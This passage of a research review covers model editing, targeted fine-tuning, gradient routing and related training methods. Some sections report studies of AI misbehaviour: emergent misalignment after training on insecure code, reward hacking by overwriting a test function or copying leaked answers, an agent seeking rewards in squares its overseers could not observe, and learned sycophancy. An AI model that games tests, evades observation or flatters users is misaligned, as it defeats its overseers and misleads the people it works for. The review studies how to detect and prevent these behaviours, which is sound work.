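*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, traces much of that damage to the order of training. Editing studies usually train a model on one fact until it has learned it, then move on to the next and never return, so later facts can overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts several times.

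Switching FT-M to the ordinary order on Llama-3-8B raised its success on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7%, and on paraphrases from 67.2% to 91.8%. Both runs trained the same weights on the same facts, one fact at a time, so neither the choice nor the number of weights can explain the gain of almost 25 points on paraphrases. Averaging the gradient over several facts at each step then reduced the damage to other abilities, but also slightly reduced generalisation.

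To compare locations, they then trained 160 parts of Llama-3-8B separately, five in each of its 32 layers, ranging from a single matrix to the whole layer. Training almost any of these parts taught the model the facts. The corrections carried over to paraphrases best after training in the early layers (roughly 3 to 8). Training a whole layer or a whole feed-forward block gave better results on paraphrases than training one matrix, but did more damage to other abilities.

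That pattern doesn't extend to the whole network. The researchers also tried training all the weights, but left this out of the comparison, without giving figures, because it performed poorly and disrupted general abilities. They didn't train a random selection of weights spread across the model, so their study supports choosing a good layer but can't show whether a good layer beats a random selection of the same size.

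To choose the layer, they tried every location on a sample of facts, rather than looking for a fault, and kept one for each model, giving priority to general abilities over paraphrases. The locations were one matrix in layer 22 of Llama-3-8B, the whole of layer 23 in Mistral-7B, and one matrix in layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B. They then put every fact into the location chosen for that model. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters, even though tracing individual facts doesn't help to make it.

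The resulting method, LocFT-BF, did much better than specialised editors on most tests. These are the results for Llama-3-8B after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. RLEdit trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | General abilities (57.3% before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
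| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |

Across three models and three datasets, LocFT-BF had the best score on new wordings in six of nine combinations. Two of the exceptions came from CounterFact, where the "new" prompt is the old one with irrelevant text in front of it. The edited Qwen model answered only 11.8% of these prompts correctly, although it had learned 99.7% of the facts. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train with added text of this kind. LocFT-BF overtook them once it did the same, so their advantage came from the training data rather than a better choice of weights.

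*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reported that ordinary fine-tuning with small changes, such as computing the loss only on the new answer, could match or beat specialised editors when changing many facts at once. The later work extends this to 100,000 facts in Qwen2.5-72B. After the edits, the model answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly but only 57.6% of the paraphrases, which test the easiest kind of generalisation.

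### Consequences of a corrected fact

A person who learns that Britain has a new Prime Minister can usually work out who no longer lives in Downing Street. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether edited models make similar inferences. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. They then ask about:

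- the brother's own siblings, who should now include Prince
- the professions of Prince's siblings, which should now include the brother's
- the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson", the same man under his full name
- Prince's other siblings, who should stay the same
- his mother, who should also stay the same

Only the first three test the consequences of the correction. The question with the full name is closer to a paraphrase, and the last two measure unwanted changes, so the benchmark's overall average combines generalisation with preservation of existing knowledge.

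Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if it had worked on the original prompt, and a test question only if the model already knew the facts behind it. The scores therefore measure how far successful edits carried over. They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn gradients into edits. Overall averages ranged from 38% to 66%. On GPT-2 XL, the scores for consequences were lower:

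| Kind of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence (the brother's siblings) | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The new fact combined with another about its object (the siblings' professions) | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The new fact reached through another subject (the record company's founder) | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

When the question used another name for the same subject, accuracy was at least 86.8% for every model and method. An edit could therefore pass almost every test of rewording but still fail most tests of its logical consequences. The consequences were especially hard to get right for well-known subjects, which tend to have more related facts that need to change. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

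The researchers also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", without changing any weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on average on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and by 29 points on LLaMA, which has seven billion. For logical consequences about popular subjects, LLaMA scored 57.2% with the fact in its prompt and 22.0% after a ROME edit. Each method was scored on its own successful edits, so the questions weren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model could draw many of these inferences and that the edit failed to store the fact in a form the model could use for them.

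In the earlier example of a running total, an edit overrides a fact in one layer while the old answer survives in another. This may explain a minority of the errors. In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA, the edited model fell back on the old answer in 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, with words such as "unknown", and gave some other wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. In most of the failures, then, the edit had changed the answer without making it right.

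### Questions that need several facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of reasoning. In one case, they changed two facts in a model, making James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and Beijing the headquarters of the University of Glasgow. They then asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is based in. To answer "Beijing", the model had to combine both edits with a fact that nobody had edited, that the university employed Watt.

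The table shows the results for GPT-J. Each question had three wordings, and it counted as correct if the model answered at least one of them correctly. The last column gives the scores when the prompt included examples meant to get the model to write out the intermediate steps.

| Method | New facts recalled | Multi-step questions | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
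| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Editing explains only part of the difficulty. Before any edits, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly, even though it could recall every separate fact in these chains. After MEMIT's edits, that fell to 7.0%, although the edited model could recall all the facts it needed for 91.3% of the questions.

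Writing out the steps helped ROME the most, perhaps because it makes the model write the subject's name. A ROME edit takes effect when certain activations appear at the last token of that name. The question about *WALL-E* doesn't contain the words "University of Glasgow", so the edit to the university's location may have no effect until the model writes them.

Zhong and colleagues proposed an alternative, MeLLo, that leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the new facts in a separate list. The model splits the question into parts. After answering each part, it looks up the most similar fact in the list and revises its answer if the two conflict. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions this way. With the edits for 3,000 questions in place at once, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2%, compared with 5.4% for MEMIT and 6.1% for MEND. Some of MeLLo's advantage may come from splitting up the question, not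 just from putting a fact in the prompt.

RippleEdits and *MQuAKE* can't separate the effect of choosing the right weights from the effect of changing fewer weights, because neither includes a random mask or a full update. Both compare specialised editors with one another or with methods that change no weights. *MQuAKE*'s fine-tuning baseline trained one layer, with a limit on how far the weights could move, and learned fewer than half the new facts. Given the results for FT-M in its two training orders, this baseline is weak evidence of how well-run fine-tuning would perform.

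The models in these two studies are old, and newer work has done little to replace them. *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical consequences the hardest category in RippleEdits. It also describes GradSim, a 2024 measure that compares the gradients for an edited fact and a related one. GradSim is close to the overlap between prompts that should, in theory, govern carry-over, but it doesn't include a mask. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) again uses GPT-J, a 2021 model, and questions from *MQuAKE*. None of the studies discussed here tests the consequences of a weight edit in a current frontier model.

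### When the data change

The clearest case for choosing the right weights comes from image classifiers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, took classifiers trained on one kind of data and fine-tuned them on a small labelled sample of another kind. They trained either the whole network or only one block, a group of neighbouring layers. On all seven of their main datasets, the best single block beat full fine-tuning:

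| Dataset and change | Best part to train | Full fine-tuning | Best part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C, corrupted images | First block | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted images | First block | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17, new subtypes within each class | A middle block | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes within each class | A middle block | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip, labels in reverse order | Last layer | 85.9% | 93.8% |
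| Waterbirds, a misleading cue no longer works | Last layer | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA, a misleading cue no longer works | Last layer | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The pattern makes sense in simple cases. If every pixel becomes half as bright, doubling the weights that read the pixels restores the old activations for every image, including images outside the sample. If class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8 and so on, rearranging the weights of the last layer corrects every label. In both cases, changing one layer can correct the error exactly, and training the other layers can only fit chance features of a small sample. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network with few examples. As they expected, the advantage of tuning one layer over full fine-tuning on CIFAR-C shrank as they added data.

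These results show a weaker form of generalization than the phrase "distribution shift" suggests. The data changed between the original training and the fine-tuning, but the test images came from the same changed data as the fine-tuning images. For example, a classifier corrected on blurred photographs was tested on other blurred photographs. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether that correction also helped with fog.

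The single blocks also had an advantage in computation, because the researchers trained each block in turn and picked the best one using labelled images from the changed data. This took several runs instead of one. Their best automatic method needed only one run. It gives higher learning rates to layers whose gradients are larger relative to their weights. On average, it beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points, while the best block beat it by 2.8.

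Other ways of restricting the update did worse. Freezing layers whose gradients varied too much between images gave 17.3% accuracy on the reversed labels, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning. An L1 penalty on the weight changes, which in theory suits faults that lie in a few weights, did better than full fine-tuning on three datasets and worse on four.

### Repairing a fault in a known place

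Lee and colleagues also ran something close to the planted-fault test that research on memorised text still lacks. They added random noise to one part of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, then tried to restore its accuracy by training each part separately or all parts together.

| Damaged part | Training only that part | Training the best other part | Training everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 68.8% | 87.8% |
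| Second block | 92.6% | 59.7% | 91.9% |
| Third block | 92.1% | 62.0% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 91.8% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When the damage was inside the network, training the wrong part gave very poor results. This is strong evidence that the choice of weights can matter, since all the runs used the same data and the wrong parts included some larger and some smaller than the right one. But training the whole network came within a point of training only the right part in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the first block was damaged, the targeted update beat the full one by 4.7 points.

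The researchers knew where the damage was, which a trainer usually doesn't. But their automatic method gave the damaged part higher learning rates without using that information, and it reached 92.0% to 92.8% in all four cases. So a simple gradient measure can find a fault that spans a whole block.

In another experiment, the classifier adapted to a stream of unlabeled, corrupted images, keeping its changes from one image to the next. On ImageNet-C, updating every weight reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. The restriction mainly prevented a collapse in accuracy. Without labels, a full update can keep reinforcing the model's mistakes.

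### Masks on language models in new settings

Work on language models from the same period shows smaller effects, but it tests the models on data that really differs from the data used to correct them. *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Child-Tuning, which updates only some of a model's weights at each step. One version selects 10% to 30% of the weights by their Fisher information on the training data and updates only those throughout training. The other selects a new random 20% to 40% of the weights at every step.

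They trained BERT-large, a model with 340 million weights, to judge how two sentences relate in meaning, such as whether one follows from the other. They used 5,000 examples from either the MNLI or the SNLI dataset, then tested the model without further training on five other datasets, including science questions and pairs of questions from a website.

| Training data | Test data | Full update | Random mask | Fisher mask |
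|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 75.3 | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| MNLI | Five other sets, average | 67.9 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 82.9 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| SNLI | Five other sets, average | 65.0 | 65.3 | 65.8 |

The Fisher mask beat the full update on the other datasets by 1.5 points after training on MNLI and by 0.8 after training on SNLI. The random mask achieved about three quarters of the first gain and two fifths of the second, so choosing the weights added less than half a point in each case. The Fisher mask's advantage over the random mask was fairly consistent, however, appearing in eight of the ten tests.

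The gains on unfamiliar data were also similar to those on familiar data (1.3 and 0.8 points). The masked model had learned the task a little better, and that improvement carried over. There is little sign that a larger share of what it learned carried over, though in theory a well-chosen mask should increase that share.

The random mask isn't a true control either. Because it changes at every step, almost every weight can move during training, and Xu and colleagues enlarge the remaining gradients to keep the average step the same. This is closer to a full update with added noise than to training a fixed subset. They tested a fixed random mask only on data like the training data, where it averaged 78.6 over four tasks, against 78.4 for the full update and 79.8 for the Fisher mask. Choosing the weights with the lowest Fisher information gave 73.1. Those weights barely affect the task, so this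 result shows that a mask can be bad, but not that the Fisher mask found the right weights. The random mask might also have gained more from a higher learning rate.

In a further experiment, they trained the model to recognise paraphrases, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its activations for each of four other tasks. The average score was 59.0 after a full update, 63.5 with random masks and 66.0 with the Fisher mask. The researchers call this task generalisation, but because each classifier was trained on its own task, the test mainly measures how much useful information the model had kept. The choice of weights affected these scores more than it affected scores on unfamiliar data.

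Skill grafting offers a cleaner way to separate the choice of weights from the training. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) starts with a full update and then undoes most of it. Each weight in the final model is

w = γ w_tuned + (1 − γ) w_original

where γ is 1 for the weights in the graft and 0 for the rest. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, it stays at 0.53 inside the graft and returns to 0.50 outside it. A good graft contains very few weights and performs about as well on the task as the fully trained model.

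Those two requirements concern the original task, so a graft can meet them and still fail in a different setting. A researcher could test a chosen graft, a random graft of the same size and the fully trained model on unfamiliar data. All three would come from the same training run, so the training examples and the number of training steps would be identical. A random graft would have difficulty passing this test, however, because the weights outside it would lose changes that the weights inside it had adapted to during training.

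### The same mistake in another subject

None of the studies discussed here corrects a mistake in one subject and then checks for the same kind of mistake in another. The school arithmetic experiments come closest to having suitable material for this test, but they tested the correction only on familiar templates. Intervention Training improved results on mathematics benchmarks outside its training data, but it could change every weight.

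None of these studies trains the located weights, an equal number of fixed random weights, and all the weights with the same data and computation, then compares the results on the consequences of a fact, another subject or a new kind of data. Child-Tuning comes closest on new data, but its random mask kept changing and its model dates from 2018. The evidence from larger language models covers only paraphrases, where the order of the training examples made a bigger measured difference than any method of finding the fault.

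## Can training be made to learn only part of what an example teaches?

Suppose a user asks a model to confirm that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and the model confirms it. Training on this exchange could teach the model arithmetic, or teach it to agree with users. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on a mixture of ordinary divisor problems and exchanges like this one, in which users proposed only correct answers. The model got better at finding common divisors, and also at finding remainders, which the dataset never explicitly mentions. But it also became more likely to confirm users' wrong answers, even when it gave the right answer if asked directly. This effect was larger in mathematics than on questions about capital cities and medicine.

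When the same examples teach two lessons, learning either one lowers the loss, so a weight that helps with either has a useful gradient. A mask based on those gradients would let the model learn both.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues demonstrated a more alarming case, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. According to The Decoder's news report *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. A control model trained on secure code did not become misaligned.

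Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found that it was far from universal among 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the training teaches. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a "misaligned persona" feature controls the effect. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers can associate with a concept, in this case a type of character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that training removed a filter on what the model says and did not give it bad aims. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the retrained GPT-4o said it would make kindness mandatory, which isn't malicious but isn't how the original model would have answered.

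The overlap between prompts suggests why a model might learn the broad lesson. Suppose the code contains ten kinds of flaw, and the score for writing each kind is the sum of two weights, one shared by all ten kinds and one specific to that kind. All the weights start at 0, and training should raise every score to 1. Each pass through the examples changes the shared weight ten times as much as any specific weight, so gradient descent ends with the shared weight at 10/11 and each specific weight at 1/11. If the shared weight affects answers to unrelated questions equally strongly, those answers receive 91% of the change. Setting the specific weights to 1 and leaving the shared weight at 0 would fit the examples just as well.

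*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. It found no strong run that kept the model better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. It also found moderate to high overlap between the shifts that fine-tuning caused in the model's activations on training prompts and on test prompts, as we would expect if the two kinds of prompt share components. But the search covered only one task and one way of steering the training, so it doesn't show that training can't reach a narrow solution.

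### Splitting a gradient into labelled features

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, proposes "intentional design", in which the trainer chooses which lessons a model learns from each example. The first step is to split the gradient into parts that people can understand, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers or another language model then label the features, for example as "pirate speech".

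Each feature has a direction d in the space of activations, and a value a for how active it is at a given position in the text. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that position, the feature's score is

average over positions of a × (d · g)

Suppose a feature's activity at one position is 2, and moving the activations in its direction lowers the loss at a rate of 0.3. That position contributes 2 × −0.3 = −0.6. Training on the text would tend to strengthen the feature, because doing so would lower the loss.

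Goodfire's example is a text in which a model does simple mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's mathematics but also make it always talk like a pirate. The scores separate these two effects and also reveal unintended ones, such as starting sentences with "So" and using encouraging language. A trainer could keep the mathematics and discard the pirate speech, or reverse the update for pirate speech so the model unlearns it. The choice could come from a user who complains about the pirate talk, or from a language model that checks every example against written principles.

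Training changes weights, but the scores describe activations, so a feature's score doesn't show which weights would strengthen that feature or what else those weights do. The essay calls this decomposition "somewhat hacky" and says the approach will need tools that work directly on weights, such as parameter decomposition.

Most of intentional design is still a proposal. The essay shows how a gradient splits into features, but it doesn't show a model that learned the mathematics without the pirate speech. It says that current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours and that suitable algorithms exist, but it doesn't describe those algorithms. Its main practical result comes from separate work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In that work, Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to supply the reward for reinforcement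 learning. Goodfire says this worked well and held up over billions of tokens of training, but the essay gives no figures. The method changes the reward rather than selecting among the parts of a gradient, so the result is not direct evidence that a model could learn the mathematics without the pirate speech.

### Why removing a direction from the gradient fails

Goodfire warns that deleting the pirate-speech direction from the gradient won't stop the model from learning to talk like a pirate, because if fitting the data requires a concept, the model will learn another way to express it.

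A model with two weights, p and q, shows why. Suppose its tendency to talk like a pirate is p + q, where p acts through the feature labelled "pirate speech" and q acts through something without a label. Both weights start at 0, and fitting the training text requires p + q = 1.

| What the trainer does | p after training | q after training | Pirate speech in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains normally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
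| Deletes the gradient for p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds 1 to the total during training only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the gradient for p leaves the error in place, so q keeps growing until the model talks like a pirate as much as before. Adding 1 to the total removes the error, so neither weight changes.

Preventative steering, introduced in 2025, uses the approach in the last row. It adds a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers find the vector by comparing responses that show the trait with responses that suppress it. Adding the vector while the model is in use strengthens the trait, but adding it during fine-tuning leaves the trait weaker afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model no longer has to shift in that direction to fit the data. After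 fine-tuning, the trainer removes the vector and keeps the fine-tuned weights.

The strength of the vector matters. In the example above, adding only 0.5 would leave half of the pirate speech, while adding 2 would push both weights to −0.5 and make the model avoid pirate speech more than it did at the start. A persona vector may also affect behavior other than the trait it is named for. If a vector for sycophancy also makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, training will compensate for that too. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests for such effects by applying vectors for sycophancy and hallucination at 13 strengths, from 0 to 3, and measuring the trait, the model's coherence, its general knowledge and its compliance with harmful requests at each one.

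Concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. For the pirate, this would be no better than deleting the gradient, because q could still take over. It makes more sense when the trainer wants the model to reproduce the training answers without relying on a general concept. In the example with ten kinds of flaw, removing the shared weight's contribution during training would force each specific weight to rise to 1. The model would then write insecure code as the examples require, but its answers to unrelated questions would stay the same. In a real model, the result depends on how specific the remaining features are. If another general feature can produce the same answers, training may strengthen that one instead.

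### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted lesson but confines it to a part that the trainer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this with masks that depend on the training example. The whole network still produces each answer, but during backpropagation the mask blocks the gradient everywhere except in the part assigned to that kind of example. The trainer can therefore choose where a function will be learned, instead of having to locate it in a trained model as with an ordinary mask for a targeted update.

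The researchers first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, which they trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. They added extra neurons before training, directed the learning from selected words in those stories mainly to the extra neurons, and deleted the extra neurons at the end. The usual alternative is to filter the unwanted stories out of the training data. When the researchers had labelled all the forest stories, filtering gave the result that was hardest to undo by further training. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better, because filtering left the unlabelled stories in the training data. But gradient routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories.

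The advantage with missing labels comes from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled stories first creates useful features in the extra neurons. Those features also help predict unlabelled forest stories, because the whole network takes part in the prediction. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about forests. In the last row of the pirate table, the added vector removes the error in the same way.

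A larger experiment used a model with 700 million weights and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deleting the assigned neurons, the researchers trained the model briefly on general text and then on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge came back. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than the original model's on virology text, but only 0.032 higher on general text. The virology increase was still 0.171 when the 20 tokens were left out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

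Their third experiment comes closest to learning only part of what an example teaches. A program moved around a small grid containing a diamond, which the researchers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they didn't. They could see which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the program could tell which squares they could check. When they rewarded it based on what they could see, it learned to avoid ghosts they could observe and seek nearby ghosts they couldn't. With gradient routing, they trained it to reach either square, but used observed diamonds to update one module and observed ghosts to update another. Afterwards, they used only the diamond module. With 5% of the squares under observation, this did about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

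The researchers' summary, also titled *Gradient Routing*, says the method needs careful tuning of which tokens to route, how much of the network to use and what learning rates to set. It also warns that some abilities are hard to separate because networks tend to learn them together. Even separating the representations of handwritten digits 0–4 from those of 5–9 took a strong additional penalty. According to the summary, the approach is most likely to fail because it reduces general performance.

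### Selective Gradient Masking and its successor

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The trainer sets aside the weights of a few attention heads and neurons in every layer. Text labelled unwanted can update only those weights. For some of the text labelled acceptable, the model runs with those weights set to zero, so that it learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model normally.

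The researchers tested how well this works when labels are missing by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

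In a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia and removed biology. At the same level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles did, and more than also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% or 6%. They then tried to restore the biology by further training:

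| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, which alters a finished model | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

This is much better evidence of removal than a high loss right after deletion, because a bypassed mechanism usually recovers quickly. Shilov and colleagues also found that SGTM left the model somewhat worse in general, which may explain part of its resistance to retraining. They measured only how well the models predict text, because models this small can't be meaningfully tested for dangerous abilities.

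A successor called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) works in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each restricted subject and trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, switching off a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject nearly as well as never training on the subject.

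LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this main comparison. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, then taught it each restricted subject through a separate LoRA adapter that they could later remove. When the labels are accurate, much of the benefit therefore seems to come from storing the knowledge separately. GRAM did better than LoRA when half the data had no labels, as we would expect from absorption. It also did better when the researchers switched on several modules at once.

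Separating functions during training might also make later corrections safer. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this idea with models that separate biology from other subjects to different degrees, produced by using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

### Does routing work in fine-tuning?

SGTM and GRAM are applied from the start of training, but someone correcting an error usually has a finished model. Members of the team that developed gradient routing tried several ways of using it to remove knowledge by fine-tuning, and none worked. One member suspects that it is too late to separate concepts once a model has settled on a way of representing them, but concedes that this suspicion may reflect a lack of imagination. Roland and colleagues leave open how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which is an ordinary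 fine-tuning task.

Goodfire takes nearly the opposite view, expecting most of the early benefits of intentional design to come after pretraining, when the model's features have formed and interpretability tools can label them. Both positions could be right. Stable features make it easier to see what an example would teach, but if one feature serves several purposes, seeing it doesn't let the trainer separate those purposes.

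Routing also needs labels, and a new kind of bad behaviour may not have any. In 2026, a researcher with a single graphics card tried to replace the labels with a steering vector, a direction in the activations or gradients that separates two kinds of response. The experiment tested reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. A four-billion-weight model could pass programming tests by overwriting the function that ran them. The researcher derived the vector from a small set of cheating and honest solutions, and used it to route the learning from suspected cheating into a removable adapter.

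In the first version of the experiment, the final model cheated on 32% of problems without routing and on none with it. But routing worked equally well with a vector that separated texts about vampires from texts about werewolves. The researcher had added cheating examples from another source to speed up training, so almost any meaningful direction could distinguish them from the model's own solutions. When the model wrote all the solutions itself, no vector found without labels scored above 0.45 at identifying cheating (1 is perfect), while one based on the true labels scored 0.69.

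The researcher then used the vector only to set the starting weights of two adapters, hoping to concentrate the cheating in one of them. The model cheated on 53% of problems after training and on 19.5% once that adapter was removed. However, a control with the direction reversed cheated on only 22%, so little of the improvement seems to depend on the direction.

### Using gradients to choose the examples

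A gradient that is too imprecise to separate the lessons in an example may still show which one the example mainly teaches. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients this way to find solutions that got the right answer for the wrong reason. In the paper's mathematics problems, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, so a model could copy it and still write a plausible explanation.

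To make a fingerprint of a solution, the method inserts small LoRA adapters into the five layers that change the model's activations most. It then calculates the gradient that would make the solution more likely and compresses it into a shorter list of numbers. An automatic procedure sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A person, or in these experiments a strong language model, looks at 16 typical solutions from each group and decides which group contains the cheating. On logic and programming problems, the method identified cheating with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model already has the answer.

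They then stopped reinforcement learning before cheating became dominant, collected the model's correct answers, dropped those whose fingerprints looked suspicious, and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the real task, with loophole-based answers excluded for mathematics and programming.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning throughout | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
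| Model at the point where filtering began | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the fingerprint selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

Selecting examples by fingerprint beat random selection, which is a good control, by about five to seven points. This supports Goodfire's premise that a gradient carries information about what an example teaches. But the method keeps or discards whole examples, and fine-tuning on the ones it keeps updates the weights as usual. It couldn't separate the mathematics from the pirate speech, because every example contains both.

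### Penalties that locate nothing

Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting what a model learns, most of which don't look for features or responsible weights. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to make it misbehave only on medical questions. This tested whether training can produce a narrow change when a broad one comes more easily. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to mark where the misbehavior should stop.

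Adding these examples to the training data didn't help, and even slightly lowered the model's general alignment. Giving them more weight did help, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. A KL penalty gave a better trade-off. The trainer minimises

loss on the new task + β × (KL divergence from the original model on the 300 examples)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The new model can change its medical answers freely, but pays a price for answering the other prompts differently from the original model. DPO, with pairs of better and worse answers to those prompts, did about as well. Azarbal and colleagues also cite an independent finding that a KL penalty beats mixed data on the same medical dataset. So a narrower solution does exist, although ordinary training doesn't find it.

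Part of the gap between the KL penalty and mixed data may come from the examples. The model hadn't written the helpful answers itself, so training on them taught it the habits of that dataset, whereas the penalty only discouraged it from changing. In a discussion of the results, the researchers agreed that the test was worth repeating with answers generated by the original model.

In the experiment with common divisors, a different method had the best average result. Before each step, it removed from the task's gradient the part that would change the loss on the protective examples. Goodfire's warning about deleting a direction concerns one chosen in advance for a single concept, which training can avoid. This method instead takes its direction from the gradient on the protective examples. If the model found another way to become sycophantic that affected those examples, their gradient would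 reflect it. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only six runs and the margins of error were wide.

All these methods mainly protect what the examples cover. In a further test, the researchers taught Gemma to choose colours according to a word and a position, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data restored accuracy mostly on that word alone. Adding five words from one category also improved accuracy on some other categories, but words about negative emotions, the category closest to the reversed one, recovered slowest. A trainer therefore has to know roughly where a correction might spread too far, which intentional design is meant to learn from the gradient.

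The comparison leaves out preventative steering and gradient routing, which Azarbal and colleagues suggest testing next. Until someone tests them, a KL penalty is the natural baseline for any method that is said to benefit from finding the right features.

### Should interpretability tools guide training?

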